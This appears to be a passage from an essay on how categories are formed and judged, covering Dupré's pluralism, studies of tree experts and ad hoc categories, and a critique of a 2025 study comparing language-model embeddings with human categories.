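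A category based on appearance is still fine for someone who cares only about appearance. Davis imagines a park where some of the ducks are realistic robots. A visitor who only wants to watch ducks can count the robots as ducks, but a vet can't.

### Several good ways to sort the same things

The philosopher John Dupré thinks that such cases are normal and that several classifications of the same things can be equally real. He calls this view promiscuous realism and defended it in *The Disorder of Things* (1993). One of his examples is the lily family, in which botanists at the time included onions and garlic. Cooks have no reason to think of garlic as a kind of lily, because they care about its flavour. The cooks' category still depends on real similarities between plants, so Dupré sees no reason to consider it less real than the botanists' category.

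Dupré requires less of a real kind than Mill or Boyd did, and perhaps too little. If every purpose produces a real kind, then things that weigh over 25 kilograms are a real kind for people who load lorries. Dupré can answer that some groupings support many more predictions than others. That answer makes being a kind a matter of degree, which was roughly Towry's complaint against Mill, but it doesn't imply that the cook classifies garlic wrongly.

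In *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts*, Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran (1997) asked taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers to sort local trees into groups, to study how people's work affects their categories. The taxonomists and maintenance workers both sorted mainly by the trees' form but weighted features differently. The landscapers sorted by use, such as whether a tree suits a city street. All three groups knew a great deal about the same trees, so ignorance can't explain the differences.

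The researchers also asked which trees were likely to share an unfamiliar property. The taxonomists' and maintenance workers' answers followed the groups they had made, but the landscapers' answers did not. The landscapers evidently had more than one way of grouping trees and didn't rely on their planting categories to answer a biological question. The experts gave special weight to the genus, the level of oaks and maples, in their reasoning.

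A category that greatly shortens descriptions must predict many features at once, which suggests that it is useful when we don't yet know which question we will need to answer. For example, "oak" helps with questions about leaves, wood and disease. "Good street tree" is more useful than "oak" to a landscaper planting a street, but less useful if a new fungus arrives.

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied categories made for a single goal, such as things to take from a burning house. This category would have very low category utility, because children, jewellery and photograph albums have little else in common, but it would be very useful in a fire. *Ad Hoc Categories* (1983) reported that people find some members of such categories more typical than others, as they do with birds. But the members are only weakly associated with the category in memory, so people seem to work out these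 categories when they need them. As with "wiggin", a listener can construct the category from the phrase.

Barsalou later found that the best examples of these categories often differ from the average ones. Most foods people eat on a diet contain some calories, but the best example has as few as possible. Something similar can happen with natural kinds. When Lynch, Coley and Medin asked tree experts how good an example of a tree various species were, the experts rated tall species above those of average height. Typicality can therefore reflect what people want from a category, as well as how close a member is to the middle of a cluster.

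### Comparing people's categories with those of language models

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, asked whether people or language models compress their categories more. They used the results of three classic psychology studies, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. For each of more than 40 models, they took the list of numbers that represents each item. They then used k-means, the clustering algorithm applied earlier to the nine dogs, to sort these lists into as many clusters as there were human categories.

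The clusters resembled the human categories, with the models scoring about 0.55 at their best-performing layer on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. BERT-large, an older model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times larger. The researchers also report an average score of about 0.45 for the numbers that enter each model before it considers any context. That average is hard to reconcile with their detailed results for this stage, where no listed model scores above 0.29 on any of the three studies.

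The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close a model's numbers for each item, such as "robin", were to its numbers for the category name, "bird", and compared the results with people's typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2, though BERT-large reached 0.38 on one of the studies and the text half of CLIP reached 0.53. So the models' numbers group items roughly as people do but only weakly reflect which members people consider typical.

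To compare compression, the researchers combined the two things that a good set of categories should keep small:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their cluster)

Here I(X; C) is the mutual information between an item, X, and its cluster, C. If 48 items form eight clusters of six, knowing an item's cluster narrows 48 possibilities to six, which is 3 bits of information. The second term measures how spread out the clusters are, and β, which the researchers set to 1, is its weight. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters they tried. Shani and colleagues concluded that the models favour statistical compression, while people accept less efficient categories that keep more of the differences between members.

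The comparison doesn't support so strong a conclusion. K-means makes clusters as tight as it can, so it directly reduces the second term of L. People's ratings don't come with lists of numbers, so the distances for the human categories presumably have to come from a model too. In that case, k-means has an advantage however people categorize. If a vet sorted the nine dogs by breed, a program that sorted them by weight would easily produce groups with less variation in weight, but that wouldn't show the vet was bad at compression.

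The first term, I(X; C), can also give lopsided clusters a good score for compression. If k-means put 41 of the 48 items in one cluster and each of the other seven in its own, I(X; C) would fall from 3 bits to 1, even though knowing that an item is in the largest cluster gives almost no information about it. The result shows that people's categories are not the most compact way to group the models' numbers, but it doesn't show how well people compress their own experience, which includes how birds look and sound.

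The evidence on typicality is more direct but also limited. The main text describes comparing each item with the name of its category, but the appendix describes comparing it with the centre of a cluster. A model might represent typicality in a way that simple distances don't capture. The researchers also needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

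Shani and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a model's L and its score on a broad multiple-choice exam (r = −0.20, p = 0.51). They take this as evidence that compression doesn't predict ability. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4.

Later evidence is mixed. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, had more human-like representations. Shani and colleagues had found an effect of size in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, but not in English. *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2026) reports that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same efficiency principle as in people, though some other advanced models end up with simpler systems. This counts against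 a general contrast between models that compress and people who don't.

On the other hand, *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the objects, concepts and emotions that people and models associate with ambiguous material. The models' answers formed tighter clusters than people's, with less overlap. This result doesn't depend on L, and it fits the claim that models lose some human nuance, at least in this task.

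### Categories that other people don't share

L and the other compression measures that don't include a listener measure the categories of one person or one model at a time. A category can score well on all of them and still cause trouble because other people use the same word differently.

Suppose half of the people who label the snakes never learned to separate the two kinds and write "kingsnake" on every bag. The handler can't tell who wrote which label. About 0.5% of the snakes labelled "kingsnake" are now coral snakes, so picking one up by hand loses the handler about five minutes on average, the same as using the hook. The handler may as well use the hook every time, so the distinction no longer saves any time, even though half of the labellers still make it perfectly.

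Job titles can lose their value in the same way. Davis mentions a sorting worker who becomes "Vice President of Sorting" with the same tasks and pay. Suppose two thirds of jobs are badly paid and have modest titles, and the rest are well paid and have grand ones. A job's title then gives 0.92 bits of information about its pay, which is enough to determine whether the pay is good. If employers give grand titles to half of the badly paid workers, the figure falls to 0.25 bits. The workers with new titles may be pleased, but people reading job advertisements now learn less about pay from the titles.

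A category that everybody already uses can therefore be worth keeping even if a rival predicts slightly better. Alexander gives this as a reason for sticking to the biologists' rule about whales, although he considers the rule somewhat arbitrary. Astronomers had a similar reason to agree on one definition of "planet", because Pluto has some of the usual features of planets and lacks others.

People who need a different grouping can sometimes invent a new word instead of changing the old one. When the traveller explains genetics, Solomon can agree that animals related by descent deserve their own word, and suggest that the traveller invent one without changing the meaning of *behemah*.
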